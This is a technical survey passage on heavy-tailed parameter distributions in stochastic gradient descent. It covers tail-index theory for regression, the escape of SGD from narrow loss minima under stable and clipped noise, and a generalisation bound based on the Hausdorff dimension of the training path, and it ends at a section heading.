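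In *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020) simulated the case $\eta=1/2$ for ten million steps. The theorem predicts $\alpha\approx2.90$, and their fit gave $2.95\pm0.06$. A statistical test could not rule out a log-normal tail, even though the tail in this example is proven to follow a power law. Ziyin and colleagues' approximate formula for one parameter gives $\alpha=3$ at this step size and is exact at $\alpha=2$.

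### Many parameters

With $d$ parameters, $w$ and $a$ are vectors and the factor is the matrix $I-\eta A$, with $A=\frac1b\sum_i a_ia_i^\top$. For standard Gaussian inputs, one can find the variance threshold without the theorem. Take any fixed vector $v$ and compute the average squared length after one multiplication:

$$\mathbb{E}\|(I-\eta A)v\|^2=\|v\|^2-2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[v^\top Av]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|Av\|^2.$$

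The middle average is $\|v\|^2$. The last one is a double sum over pairs of batch points, divided by $b^2$. Each of the $b$ pairs that match a point with itself contributes $(d+2)\|v\|^2$, and each of the other $b(b-1)$ pairs contributes $\|v\|^2$. The total is

$$\mathbb{E}\|(I-\eta A)v\|^2=\rho\,\|v\|^2,\qquad \rho=1-2\eta+\eta^2\,\frac{b+d+1}{b}.$$

Each step multiplies the mean squared distance from $w^*$ by $\rho$ and adds a fixed amount, $\eta^2ds^2/b$, from the errors in the targets. The mean squared distance stays bounded exactly when $\rho<1$, which means

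$$\eta<\frac{2b}{b+d+1}.$$

This is the threshold that Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues found. If the inputs have variance $\sigma^2$ instead of 1, it becomes $\sigma^2$ times smaller. Some values for $\sigma=1$ are:

| Parameters $d$ | Batch of 1 | Batch of 10 | Batch of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.020 |

When $b$ is much smaller than $d$, the threshold is close to $2b/d$, so the ratio $\eta/b$ determines whether the variance is finite. When $b$ is much larger than $d$, the threshold approaches 2, the stability limit of gradient descent without noise, and a larger batch hardly changes it. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues also proved that $\alpha$ decreases with the dimension and that, as long as $\alpha\ge1$, it decreases with the step size and the input variance and increases with the batch size.

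Heavier tails bring no benefit in this example. The population loss is $\frac12\|w-w^*\|^2+\frac12s^2$, so its average over the stationary distribution is infinite whenever $\alpha\le2$. Below the threshold, the mean squared distance settles at

$$\frac{\eta\,d\,s^2}{2b-\eta(b+d+1)},$$

which rises with the step size. For $d=100$ and $b=10$ it is $0.9s^2$ at $\eta=0.09$ and $15s^2$ at $\eta=0.17$. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues took the link between small $\alpha$ and good generalisation from earlier work on neural networks. Their regression theorems don't establish it.

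The range of step sizes that give a stationary distribution with infinite variance is also narrower in high dimensions. With one parameter and $b=1$, it runs from 0.67 to 2.42. With $d=100$ and $b=10$, expanding the logarithm to second order gives a range of roughly 0.180 to 0.181, above which SGD diverges. The range is so narrow because the length of $(I-\eta A)v$ averages over many coordinates and therefore varies little from step to step. This applies to inputs that vary equally in all directions. If a few directions dominate, as they often do in real data, the range should be wider.

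The narrow range casts doubt on an experiment in the same paper. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues ran SGD on a 100-dimensional regression with one fixed Gaussian dataset, step sizes from 0.02 to 0.2 and batches of 1 to 20. They averaged the last 500 of 1,000 steps and repeated this 1,600 times for each setting. The estimated $\alpha$ fell as $\eta$ rose or $b$ fell, and it was below 1 in the most extreme settings. But for a batch of one,

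$$\|(I-\eta aa^\top)v\|^2=\|v\|^2+\eta\,(a^\top v)^2\,(\eta\|a\|^2-2),$$

so a step increases the distance whenever $\|a\|^2>2/\eta$. At $\eta=0.2$ that limit is 10, whereas $\|a\|^2$ is around 100 for Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions. Practically every step then moves the parameters outwards, and there is no stationary distribution. The lowest estimates probably describe diverging runs.

The original proofs had gaps as well. In *Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Damek and Mentemeier (2024) point out that one theorem used a density on the space of all $d\times d$ matrices, although $I-\eta A$ is always symmetric and so lies in a lower-dimensional part of that space. They also point out that an inequality in another proof fails near one end of its range. They repaired the results with a different theory of random matrix products. This theory requires that the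 matrices leave no finite collection of smaller subspaces unchanged as a whole, and that some product of them stretches one direction more than all others. Gaussian inputs satisfy both requirements. The theory also allows inputs from a finite set, which matters for offline SGD (see "What remains of heavy tails when the dataset is finite").

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues concluded that a Lévy-driven SDE is a better model of SGD than a Brownian one when $\alpha<2$. However, the quantity that becomes approximately α-stable is a long sum of SGD iterates, not the noise in a single step. Hodgkinson and Mahoney note that a Brownian SDE can also have a heavy-tailed stationary distribution if its noise grows in proportion to the gradient. Heavy-tailed parameters are therefore not evidence for Lévy noise in particular.

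### Other losses

For losses other than least squares, the factor depends on where the parameters are. Hodgkinson and Mahoney dealt with this by bounding it from above and below. For SGD with a batch of one, let $\nabla^2f$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and define

$$R(z)=\sup_w\|I-\eta\nabla^2f(w,z)\|,\qquad r(z)=\liminf_{\|w\|\to\infty}\sigma_{\min}\big(I-\eta\nabla^2f(w,z)\big).$$

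Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value, the least factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. So $R$ is the most that a step on data point $z$ can stretch distances anywhere, and $r$ is the least that it stretches them far from the origin. The main assumptions are $\mathbb{E}\log R<0$ and a positive probability that $r>1$. A stationary distribution then exists, and two exponents describe its tail:

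$$\mathbb{E}R^\beta=1,\qquad\mathbb{E}r^\alpha=1,\qquad\beta\le\alpha.$$

For any $\epsilon>0$, the tail probability is at most a constant times $t^{-(\beta-\epsilon)}$ for large $t$. It also exceeds some constant times $t^{-(\alpha+\epsilon)}$ at arbitrarily large $t$. In one-parameter least squares, $r$ and $R$ are equal, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal the Kesten–Goldie index.

In higher dimensions the guarantee can be very loose. Hodgkinson and Mahoney ran regularised linear regression on a dataset of 4,898 wines with 12 attributes, using settings at which SGD was barely stable. The fitted tail index was about 0.45, but the theory, applied to blocks of 12 steps, guaranteed only that the index was at most 22.

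The assumptions are also hard to meet. If the loss on a data point is flat or curves downwards in some direction at some $w$, then $\|I-\eta\nabla^2f\|\ge1$ there, so $R\ge1$ for that point. In a neural network this should happen for practically every data point, which makes $\mathbb{E}\log R<0$ impossible. Even unregularised least squares fails the one-step test when the batch is smaller than the number of parameters, because some directions receive no gradient. Analysing several steps together can solve this problem for least squares, because the Hessians are constant, but not for a typical network. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues know of no popular non-convex problem that satisfies all the assumptions.

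Their own example is logistic regression, a convex problem, with a random penalty on the size of the parameters. A penalty is needed because the gradient of the logistic loss at any given data point stays bounded however large the parameters are. Without a penalty, steps do not grow with distance, so the multiplicative mechanism never starts. With a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, the factor that multiplies large parameters at each step can exceed 1 in every direction only if $\eta\lambda>2$. A fixed $\lambda$ that large would make SGD diverge, but a random $\lambda$ can occasionally exceed $2/\eta$ while SGD still contracts on average.

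For networks, the evidence is experimental. Hodgkinson and Mahoney trained a network with four hidden units on the wine data for about 2.5 million steps per setting and fitted power laws to the step lengths. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.025 lowered the estimated index from 4.1 to 3.0, and reducing the batch size from 10 to 1 lowered it from 6.0 to 3.0. Both changes are in the direction the regression theory predicts. The estimates are fragile, though. The fitted index for the optimiser Adam was 2.1, suggesting heavier tails than SGD's, but Adam's steps appeared to have very light tails in the plotted distributions.

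### After finitely many steps

The power law describes the tail of the stationary distribution, which SGD approaches but never reaches. With Gaussian inputs and errors and a fixed starting point, the parameters after $k$ steps are polynomials in finitely many Gaussian variables, so all their moments are finite for every $k$. Damek and Mentemeier proved more generally that, after any fixed number of steps, the tail falls faster than $t^{-\alpha}$, provided that the random factors and the additive noise have finite moments of order slightly above $\alpha$.

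The one-parameter case shows how the variance becomes infinite. At $\eta=2/3$, where $\rho=1$, each step adds $\frac49s^2$ to the mean squared distance, which therefore grows linearly without limit. Damek and Mentemeier proved that the moment of order $\alpha$ grows linearly in general. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues had shown only that, for $\alpha>1$, it grows no faster than $k^\alpha$.

At $\eta=1$ the mean squared distance more than doubles at every step and exceeds $10^{30}s^2$ after 100 steps. But the typical per-step factor on the distance is about 0.66, so most runs stay close to $w^*$. Almost all of the average comes from runs too rare to appear in any experiment.

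The bulk of the distribution settles much sooner than the tail. For Gaussian inputs with $\alpha>1$, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the distance to the stationary distribution shrinks geometrically when measured by a Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between 1 and $\alpha$. This measure gives limited weight to the far tail, so a run can look stationary while its tail still follows the power law over only a limited range.

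Researchers still use the regression theory to explain early training. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) develops equations that predict the mean and variance of the parameters during training. The error in the predicted variance grew as the estimated tail index of the losses over the first 50 steps fell, in some cases below 2. The paper attributes the heavy tails to multiplication by random batch Hessians. That may well be the mechanism, but 50 steps are too few to assume a stationary distribution, so an index below 2 does not show that any variance was infinite.

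### When one parameter fits every data point

Condition 4 of the Kesten–Goldie theorem excludes an important case. If $y=aw^*$ exactly for every data point, then every gradient is zero at $w^*$, and a run that reaches $w^*$ stays there. The additive noise disappears and only the factors remain:

$$w_k-w^*=M_kM_{k-1}\cdots M_1\,(w_0-w^*).$$

Since $\mathbb{E}\log|M|<0$, this product goes to zero with probability 1. The stationary distribution puts all its mass at $w^*$, so it has no tail, even though the equation $\mathbb{E}|M|^\alpha=1$ still has the same root.

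Any error in the targets restores the power law, with a tail index $\alpha$ that does not depend on the size of the error. Doubling $s$ doubles every stationary deviation from $w^*$ and multiplies the constant $c$ for those deviations by $2^\alpha$. As the fit becomes exact, $c$ shrinks to zero and large deviations become rarer.

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues saw something similar with SVRG, a variant of SGD that uses occasional full gradients to cancel the noise near a minimum. For almost all step and batch sizes, SVRG ended within about $10^{-6}$ of the minimiser, with no sign of a heavy tail. Even with an exact fit, however, the average can be misleading before convergence. At $\eta=1$ with one parameter and a batch of one, the mean squared distance from $w^*$ doubles at every step, although every run converges to $w^*$ with probability 1.

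## Escape from narrow minima under heavy-tailed noise

A large jump can only carry SGD away from the single minimum of a least-squares loss, but it could help in a neural network, whose loss has many minima, by carrying SGD out of a bad one. Şimşekli and colleagues based the oldest argument for heavy tails on this idea in 2019. They combined a theorem that jump processes leave narrow basins sooner than wide ones with the common belief that models in wide basins generalise better.

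### Climbing out and jumping out

The basin of a minimum is the set of starting points from which noiseless gradient descent reaches that minimum. Suppose the loss depends on a single parameter and has a minimum at distance $a$ from both edges of its basin. Let the barrier height $H$ be the loss at the edge minus the loss at the minimum, and suppose gradient descent has noise of small strength $\varepsilon$.

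Under Brownian noise, the parameter follows $dW_t=-f'(W_t)\,dt+\varepsilon\,dB_t$. Its path is continuous, so to escape it must climb the whole barrier, of height $H$, against the gradient. The mean exit time grows like $e^{2H/\varepsilon^2}$, and the width of the basin affects only the factor multiplying this exponential.

Replace $B_t$ with the α-stable process $L_t^\alpha$ and the answer changes completely. As Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019) recount in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, the mathematicians Peter Imkeller and Ilya Pavlyukevich proved that for small $\varepsilon$ the mean exit time is

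$$\mathbb{E}\,\tau\approx\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The formula gives the mean wait for a single large jump and doesn't depend on the height $H$. In the scaling that gives this constant, the process jumps by more than $x$ at a rate of $2/(\alpha x^\alpha)$. A jump longer than $a/\varepsilon$ carries the parameter over the edge, and the mean wait for such a jump is the reciprocal of its rate. Two medium jumps rarely carry it over, because the gradient pulls the parameter back before the second one arrives.

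For SGD, $\varepsilon=\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\sigma$ and one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, so an exit takes about $\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\eta\sigma}\right)^\alpha$ steps. At $\alpha=1.5$, halving the step size multiplies the number of steps by about 2.8. In the Brownian model, the exponential factor in the exit time is $e^{2H/(\eta\sigma^2)}$, and halving the step size squares this factor.

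### A narrow basin next to a wide one

Put two minima at $-1$ and $3$, with the barrier between them at $0$. Let the narrow basin be the deeper one, with $H=1$ against $H=0.5$, and let the outer walls be steep, so that outward jumps come straight back. Only jumps in one direction now lead to the other basin, which halves the rate. The mean times are $\alpha(1/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ for the narrow basin and $\alpha(3/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ for the wide one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$:

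| Noise | Time to leave the narrow, deep basin | Time to leave the wide, shallow basin | Long-run share of time in the wide basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, $\alpha=1.2$ | 19 | 71 | 79% |
| Stable, $\alpha=1.5$ | 47 | 246 | 84% |
| Stable, $\alpha=1.9$ | 151 | 1,217 | 89% |
| Brownian | order of $e^{200}$ | order of $e^{100}$ | almost 0 |

Brownian noise favours the deep basin overwhelmingly, although it is narrow. Stable noise ignores depth and divides the time by width.

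The last column conflicts with the usual account, because among stable processes heavier tails speed up exploration but weaken the preference for wide basins. Şimşekli and colleagues wrote that a smaller $\alpha$ makes a jump into a wide basin more likely. Jumps of every kind do become more frequent, but by their own formula the ratio of times is $(m_2/|m_1|)^\alpha$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two minima. Here that ratio is $3^\alpha$, which falls as the tails get heavier.

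### When the discrete steps inherit the exit times

These formulas describe a continuous-time process, and Nguyen and colleagues asked how small the step size $\eta$ must be for SGD to behave the same way. They compared the probability that the discrete recursion is still in the basin after $K$ steps with the probability that the continuous process is still there at time $K\eta$. If one moves the edge of the basin slightly, the difference between these probabilities vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero.

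The conditions are very restrictive. One of the limits on $\eta$ shrinks like $1/d^2$ when everything else stays fixed, so it is a trillion times smaller for a model with a million parameters than for a model with one. The proof also requires some Brownian noise on top of the stable noise. Finally, it assumes that the gradient grows no faster than about the 0.7th power of the distance, but the theorem on moves between basins requires the gradient to grow faster than the distance itself, so no loss function satisfies both.

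Nguyen and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST to at least 90% accuracy, then timed how long SGD, with batches of 10 and no added noise, took to move a distance of 1. The gap between this time and the small-step exit time grew with the step size, and grew faster in larger networks. This supports the warning about step sizes, but Gaussian noise would probably produce much the same result.

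### Clipping the jumps

Practitioners often clip gradients, shortening any step longer than a threshold $u$. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise*, proved that clipping strengthens the bias towards wide basins, even though it limits the large jumps.

Let $r$ be the distance from a minimum to the nearest edge of its basin. Since no step exceeds $u$, an exit needs at least $l=\lceil r/u\rceil$ jumps. The noise in a given step is large enough for a jump with probability of order $\eta^\alpha$. The gradient then takes about $1/\eta$ steps to pull the parameter back, and each further jump has to come within that window, which has probability of order $\eta^{\alpha-1}$. Multiplying these together gives an exit time of order

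$$\eta^{-(1+(\alpha-1)\,l)}\ \text{steps}.$$

Clipping therefore barely slows the exit from a basin that needs one jump, but greatly slows the exit from wider basins. If typical jumps connect all the basins, the share of time that clipped SGD spends outside the basins with the largest $l$ goes to zero as $\eta$ goes to zero. Without clipping, the share of time that SGD spends in each basin stays positive in this limit.

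The effect may be modest at realistic step sizes. Ignoring constants, each extra jump needed to escape multiplies the exit time by $\eta^{-(\alpha-1)}$. At $\eta=0.001$, this factor is about 4 for $\alpha=1.2$ and about 16 for $\alpha=1.4$. Here too, a heavier tail gives a weaker preference, and the hierarchy nearly disappears when $\alpha$ is close to 1.

Wang and colleagues checked the exponents on a one-dimensional function with four minima, using noise with $\alpha=1.2$. Escaping one of the wide basins takes three jumps with a clipping threshold of 0.28, two with a threshold of 0.5 and one without clipping. The average exit times grew as $1/\eta$ raised to the predicted powers of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2. In long runs at $\eta=0.001$, unclipped SGD kept visiting all four minima, clipped SGD almost never visited the two narrow ones, and SGD with Gaussian noise stayed in the narrow basin where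 it started.

*Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (Wang and Rhee, 2025) extends the theory to many dimensions and to noise whose size and direction depend on the parameters. It defines the width of a basin as the smallest number of clipped jumps, with gradient descent between them, that can move SGD out of the basin. After a suitable rescaling of time, SGD behaves like a Markov chain that moves only among the minima of the widest basins.

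Two of their assumptions fit neural networks badly. The minima must be isolated points, but large networks tend to have connected sets of them. The noise must also be able to push in every direction at every $w$, but minibatch noise from $n$ data points spans at most $n-1$ directions, which is too few when a network has more parameters than data points.

### Heavy-tailed noise as a training method

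Wang and colleagues found that the gradient noise in their image tasks was not heavy-tailed at random initialisation, so they put the heavy tail in themselves. Their update uses the gradient

$$g=g_{\text{small}}+Z\,(g'_{\text{small}}-g_{\text{large}}),$$

and then clips the step. The bracket estimates the gradient noise by comparing a batch of 100 with one of 1,000 or 1,200, and $Z$ is a positive random multiplier with a power-law tail. The two small batches can be separate or the same. For the last 5,000 steps they switched to plain large-batch SGD, so that the model could settle.

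Wang and Rhee reran the comparison with $\alpha=1.4$ on three tasks. They trained LeNet on 1,200 FashionMNIST clothing images, 200 of which had random labels, and VGG11, a larger convolutional network, on SVHN house numbers and on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch | 68.8 | 82.9 | 69.8 |
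| Small batch | 68.9 | 85.9 | 74.5 |
| Small batch, clipped | 68.4 | 86.0 | 74.2 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, unclipped | 52.5 | 30.5 | 40.1 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, clipped, separate batches | 69.6 | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| Heavy-tailed noise, clipped, same batch | 70.0 | 88.2 | 75.5 |

The gain is clear on SVHN but only about one percentage point on FashionMNIST, where the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Unclipped heavy-tailed noise ruined training even at a tenth of the step size, which is a problem for the original argument because it concerned unclipped jumps.

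Wang and colleagues still raised VGG11's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.5% to 90.7% even when training included data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a larger network, VGG16, rose from 56.3% to 65.4%, though 56.3% is a low baseline.

The comparison has no control run with clipped noise of similar size but a lighter tail, for example with a constant $Z$. The results therefore show that amplified and clipped noise can help, but not whether the power law matters. Clipping also removes the heavy tail from every step.

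Wang and Rhee also trained wide residual networks by alternating steps of the optimiser Adam with clipped heavy-tailed steps. Accuracy rose in all six settings, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the largest network went from 75.4% to 78.2%. But the extra step multiplied the whole gradient, not just its noise, by roughly $1+Z$, so it also made the average move longer. They did not report the natural comparison, Adam alternating with ordinary SGD steps.

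### Does a wide basin mean a small gap?

The theorems above concern where SGD spends its time. They do not bound the generalisation gap, and they do not involve the number of data points or the population loss. Their only link to generalisation is the belief that wide or flat minima generalise better.

The theory concerns a basin's width, the distance to its edge, while the experiments measure its sharpness, the rise in training loss under small random changes to the weights. A wide basin can have a sharp bottom. Both quantities also depend on how the network is parameterised. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the parameters to a point where the basin has a different shape.

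In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested versions of sharpness that correct for such rescaling by changing each weight in proportion to its size. They ranked models by sharpness and by test error and computed the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If flat minima generalise better, the correlation should be clearly positive.

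For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. For 50 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds, it never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%. Another experiment started with 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Within groups that shared the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error, but across all groups the correlation was 0.30 for one version of sharpness and −0.36 for another.

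Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. So if a higher learning rate helps in some setting, flatness will appear to help too.

Wang and Rhee accept that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data and the task, but answer that methods which seek flat minima have improved test accuracy for language models, vision models and graph networks. This is a fair defence of their training method, but a much weaker one of the claim that ordinary SGD generalises because its noise carries it into wide basins.

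### Flat minima without stable jumps

In the Brownian model in the table above, the noise has the same strength at every parameter value and in every direction. Real gradient noise varies with the parameters, and Gaussian noise that varies in the right way also favours flat minima.

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, start from the approximation that, near a minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian divided by the batch size $b$. In a trained three-layer network on MNIST, the two matrices had a correlation of up to 0.999. SGD is then noisiest in the directions where the loss curves most. Let $\lambda$ be the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and $\lambda'$ the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. The mean escape time is proportional to

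$$\exp\left[\frac{2bH}{\eta}\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{1-s}{\lambda'}\right)\right],$$

where $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Suppose that the term with $\lambda$ contributes 10 to the exponent. Doubling the curvature reduces it to 5, and SGD escapes about 150 times sooner. Under stable noise with $\alpha=1.5$, doubling the curvature of a quadratic basin of the same depth shortens the exit time by a factor of only 1.7. So if a preference for flat minima is what needs explaining, Gaussian noise of this kind explains a much stronger one.

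Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, add that, for squared loss, the noise is also roughly proportional to the loss itself. Escape then depends on the ratio of the loss at the barrier to the loss at the minimum, and the rate is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L_{\text{barrier}}}{L_{\text{min}}}\right)^{-\left(\frac{b}{\eta\lambda}+1-\frac n2\right)},$$

where $n$ is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Take $b=5$, $\eta=0.05$, $n=4$ and a barrier with twice the loss of the minimum. Raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 makes this factor 32 times larger. Mori and colleagues also argue that such noise generically gives the parameters a heavy-tailed stationary distribution, so heavy tails and a preference for flat minima can occur together without stable jumps. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) likewise finds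 that noise of this type speeds up escape from poor minima, and derives a separate generalisation bound from it.

Wang and Rhee object that under light-tailed noise, escape time grows exponentially as the step size shrinks, becoming far longer than anyone trains. The formulas have this property, since both exponents grow with $b/\eta$. But training doesn't take place in that limit, and Xie, Sato and Sugiyama report a good fit between their theory and escapes that took from 50 to 100,000 steps.

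Every account here assumes that SGD crosses barriers between basins. But Şimşekli and colleagues cited evidence that it does not, except perhaps at the start of training, and that the bottom of the landscape is flat in most directions whatever the batch size. They could not tell whether the early jump they saw in training led to a new basin or to a better part of the same one. Once a network fits every training point exactly, its minibatch noise vanishes, so SGD can no longer escape.

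## The 2020 bound based on the Hausdorff dimension of the training path

The first heavy-tail bound, from 2020, concerns the generalisation gap itself, unlike the escape theorems. Şimşekli and colleagues treated a training run as a path through parameter space and bounded the gap at every point of that path at once. Their bound depends on the path's Hausdorff dimension, a measure of how much space it fills. When α-stable noise drives the path, this dimension is α. Heavier tails have a smaller α and so give a smaller bound.

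### Hausdorff dimension

Cover a set $G$ with pieces $A_1,A_2,\dots$ of diameter less than $\delta$, and add up their diameters raised to a power $s$. Choose the covering that makes this sum as small as possible, then let $\delta$ go to zero:

$$\mathcal H^s(G)=\lim_{\delta\to0}\,\inf\sum_i \operatorname{diam}(A_i)^s.$$

The Hausdorff dimension $\dim_H G$ is the value of $s$ at which the Hausdorff measure $\mathcal H^s(G)$ drops from infinity to zero. A line segment has dimension 1, because its measure is infinite for $s<1$, equals its length at $s=1$ and is zero for $s>1$.

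The Cantor set has a fractional dimension. It is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After $k$ rounds there are $2^k$ intervals of length $3^{-k}$, and their lengths raised to the power $s$ sum to $(2/3^s)^k$. As $k$ grows, this sum goes to infinity if $3^s<2$ and to zero if $3^s>2$. The dimension is the value of $s$ at which the limit switches, $\log2/\log3$, or about 0.63.

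The proof of the bound also uses a cruder notion, the Minkowski dimension, for which all the covering balls have the same radius $\delta$. A set has Minkowski dimension $m$ if the number of balls needed to cover it grows roughly like $\delta^{-m}$ as $\delta$ shrinks. The two dimensions agree for the Cantor set but not for the rational numbers between 0 and 1. The rationals have Hausdorff dimension 0, because one can list them and cover the $i$-th with an interval of length $\epsilon/2^i$, which makes the sum as small as one likes for every $s>0$. Their Minkowski dimension is 1, because balls of equal radius have to cover the whole interval.

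### Why a stable path has dimension α

An α-stable process typically moves a distance of order $t^{1/\alpha}$ in time $t$. It takes a time of order $\delta^\alpha$ to leave a ball of radius $\delta$, so covering a path that lasts one unit of time takes about $\delta^{-\alpha}$ such balls. Large jumps hardly affect the count, because the process continues in the same way from wherever it lands. Ignoring constants, at $\delta=0.01$ it takes 10,000 balls to cover a Brownian path ($\alpha=2$) and 100 to cover a path with $\alpha=1$.

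Xiao (2004), in *Random Fractals and Markov Processes*, surveys the rigorous results. The expected number of balls that the path hits is at most a constant divided by the least expected time the process spends in a ball around its starting point. In $d$ dimensions this time is of order

$$\int_0^1\min\!\left(1,\Big(\frac{\delta}{t^{1/\alpha}}\Big)^{d}\right)dt,$$

which is of order $\delta^\alpha$ when $\alpha<d$. For Brownian motion in the plane, where $\alpha=d=2$, there is an extra logarithm that doesn't change the dimension. In the other direction, the path spends little more than $\delta^\alpha$ in a ball of radius $\delta$ around a typical one of its points, so far fewer than $\delta^{-\alpha}$ balls cannot cover it.

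Over a time interval, an α-stable path in $d$ dimensions has Hausdorff dimension $\min(d,\alpha)$. *Lévy Processes* (2005) credits this general result to Robert Blumenthal and Ronald Getoor, who published it in 1960. For $d\ge2$ the dimension is $\alpha$, so a Brownian path, which has $\alpha=2$, has dimension 2 both in the plane and in a space of a million parameters.

The SDE for SGD also contains a gradient term, and its noise may vary with the parameters. Şimşekli and colleagues therefore worked with Feller processes, a family of Markov processes whose members here behave locally like Lévy processes. They assumed that near some reference point the process resembles a Lévy process with characteristic exponent $\psi$, defined by $\mathbb{E}\,e^{i\langle\xi,L_t\rangle}=e^{-t\psi(\xi)}$. Under technical conditions, a 1998 theorem by the mathematician René Schilling then bounds the dimension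 of the path by the Blumenthal–Getoor index

$$\beta=\inf\Big\{\lambda\ge0:\ \lim_{\|\xi\|\to\infty}\frac{|\psi(\xi)|}{\|\xi\|^{\lambda}}=0\Big\}.$$

For the isotropic α-stable process, $\psi(\xi)=\|\xi\|^\alpha$ and so $\beta=\alpha$.

When $\alpha$ is below 1, the gradient term also matters. A formula in Xiao's survey implies that stable noise with a constant drift has a path of dimension $\max(1,\alpha)$ when $d\ge2$. Şimşekli and colleagues take a local minimum as the reference point. The gradient is zero there, so the drift disappears from $\psi$ and the index can fall below 1. But the gradient is not zero along the rest of the path, so dimensions below 1 probably do not describe a whole training run.

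### Theorem 1 and its proof

Let $\mathcal W_S$ be the set of all parameter values that the process visits when it trains on dataset $S$, and let $d_H$ be a number that $\dim_H\mathcal W_S$ never exceeds, whatever the dataset. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$. Theorem 1 states that, for sufficiently large $n$ and with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}|L(w)-\hat L_S(w)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{2d_H\log(nK^2)}{n}+\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

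Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which means that moving the parameters by a distance $\delta$ changes the loss on any data point by at most $K\delta$. (The paper calls this constant $L$.)

The proof covers the path with balls of radius $\delta$. The generalisation gap changes by at most $2K\delta$ between the centre of a ball and any other point in it, so the proof only needs to bound the gap at the centres. Setting $\delta=1/(K\sqrt n)$ makes this change at most $2/\sqrt n$, which is about 0.009 for $n=50{,}000$.

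Next comes the ball count $N$. For small $\delta$ it is roughly $\delta^{-d_H}$, and the proof doubles the exponent to leave room for constants:

$$\log N\le 2d_H\log(1/\delta)=d_H\log(nK^2).$$

Hoeffding's inequality holds at each centre separately, and a union bound extends it to all $N$ centres, as for any finite list of candidate models. Here $\log N$ is $d_H\log(nK^2)$, which does not directly involve the number of parameters.

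Hoeffding's inequality needs candidates that do not depend on the dataset, but the path does depend on it. The proof therefore holds the algorithm's random choices fixed and covers the union $\mathcal W$ of the paths for every possible dataset. To control the dimension of this union, Theorem 1 assumes that there are only countably many possible data points. The datasets are then countable too, and the Hausdorff dimension of a countable union of sets is the supremum of their dimensions. Digital images satisfy this assumption, although one NeurIPS reviewer of Şimşekli and colleagues' paper thought a countable data space unrealistic.

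### The assumptions behind the ball count

Theorem 1 has four assumptions, H1 to H4. H1 requires a bounded, Lipschitz loss. The error rate is bounded but not Lipschitz, and the cross-entropy loss used in training is not bounded, so neither satisfies H1. The Lipschitz constant $K$ matters little, since it appears only inside the logarithm. H2 requires the union $\mathcal W$ to have finite diameter and the algorithm's random choices to be independent of the data. The independence condition excludes methods that choose their batches according to the examples. H3 requires the uniform dimension $d_H$ to exist. The number of parameters always qualifies, so H3 excludes nothing by itself, but the bound is useful only if $d_H$ is small.

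H4 is a strong assumption. It requires a measure on parameter space for which every small ball of radius $r$ around a point of $\mathcal W$ has mass between $ar^s$ and $br^s$, for some fixed positive $a$, $b$ and $s$. This forces the Hausdorff and Minkowski dimensions of $\mathcal W$ to be equal, which the proof needs because its union bound counts balls of equal radius.

Şimşekli and colleagues defend H4 on the grounds that the two dimensions agree for the path of a stable process. But Theorem 1 requires them to agree for the union of the paths over all datasets, which doesn't follow from agreement on each path. For example, a single rational number has dimension 0 in both senses, but the set of all rational numbers has Minkowski dimension 1. Similarly, countably many low-dimensional paths could come arbitrarily close to every point in some region of parameter space, and their union would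 then have a Minkowski dimension equal to the number of parameters. H4 rules this out by assumption, and that assumption is much of the reason the parameter count drops out of the bound.

The theorem holds only for sufficiently large $n$, and nobody knows how large that is. Dimension describes the path in the limit of ever smaller balls, but with 50,000 data points and $K=100$ the radius is fixed at about 0.000045. If the path looks more complicated at that scale than its dimension suggests, $n$ is still too small for the theorem to apply. Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge the unknown threshold as a limitation.

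### Theorem 2 and the correction

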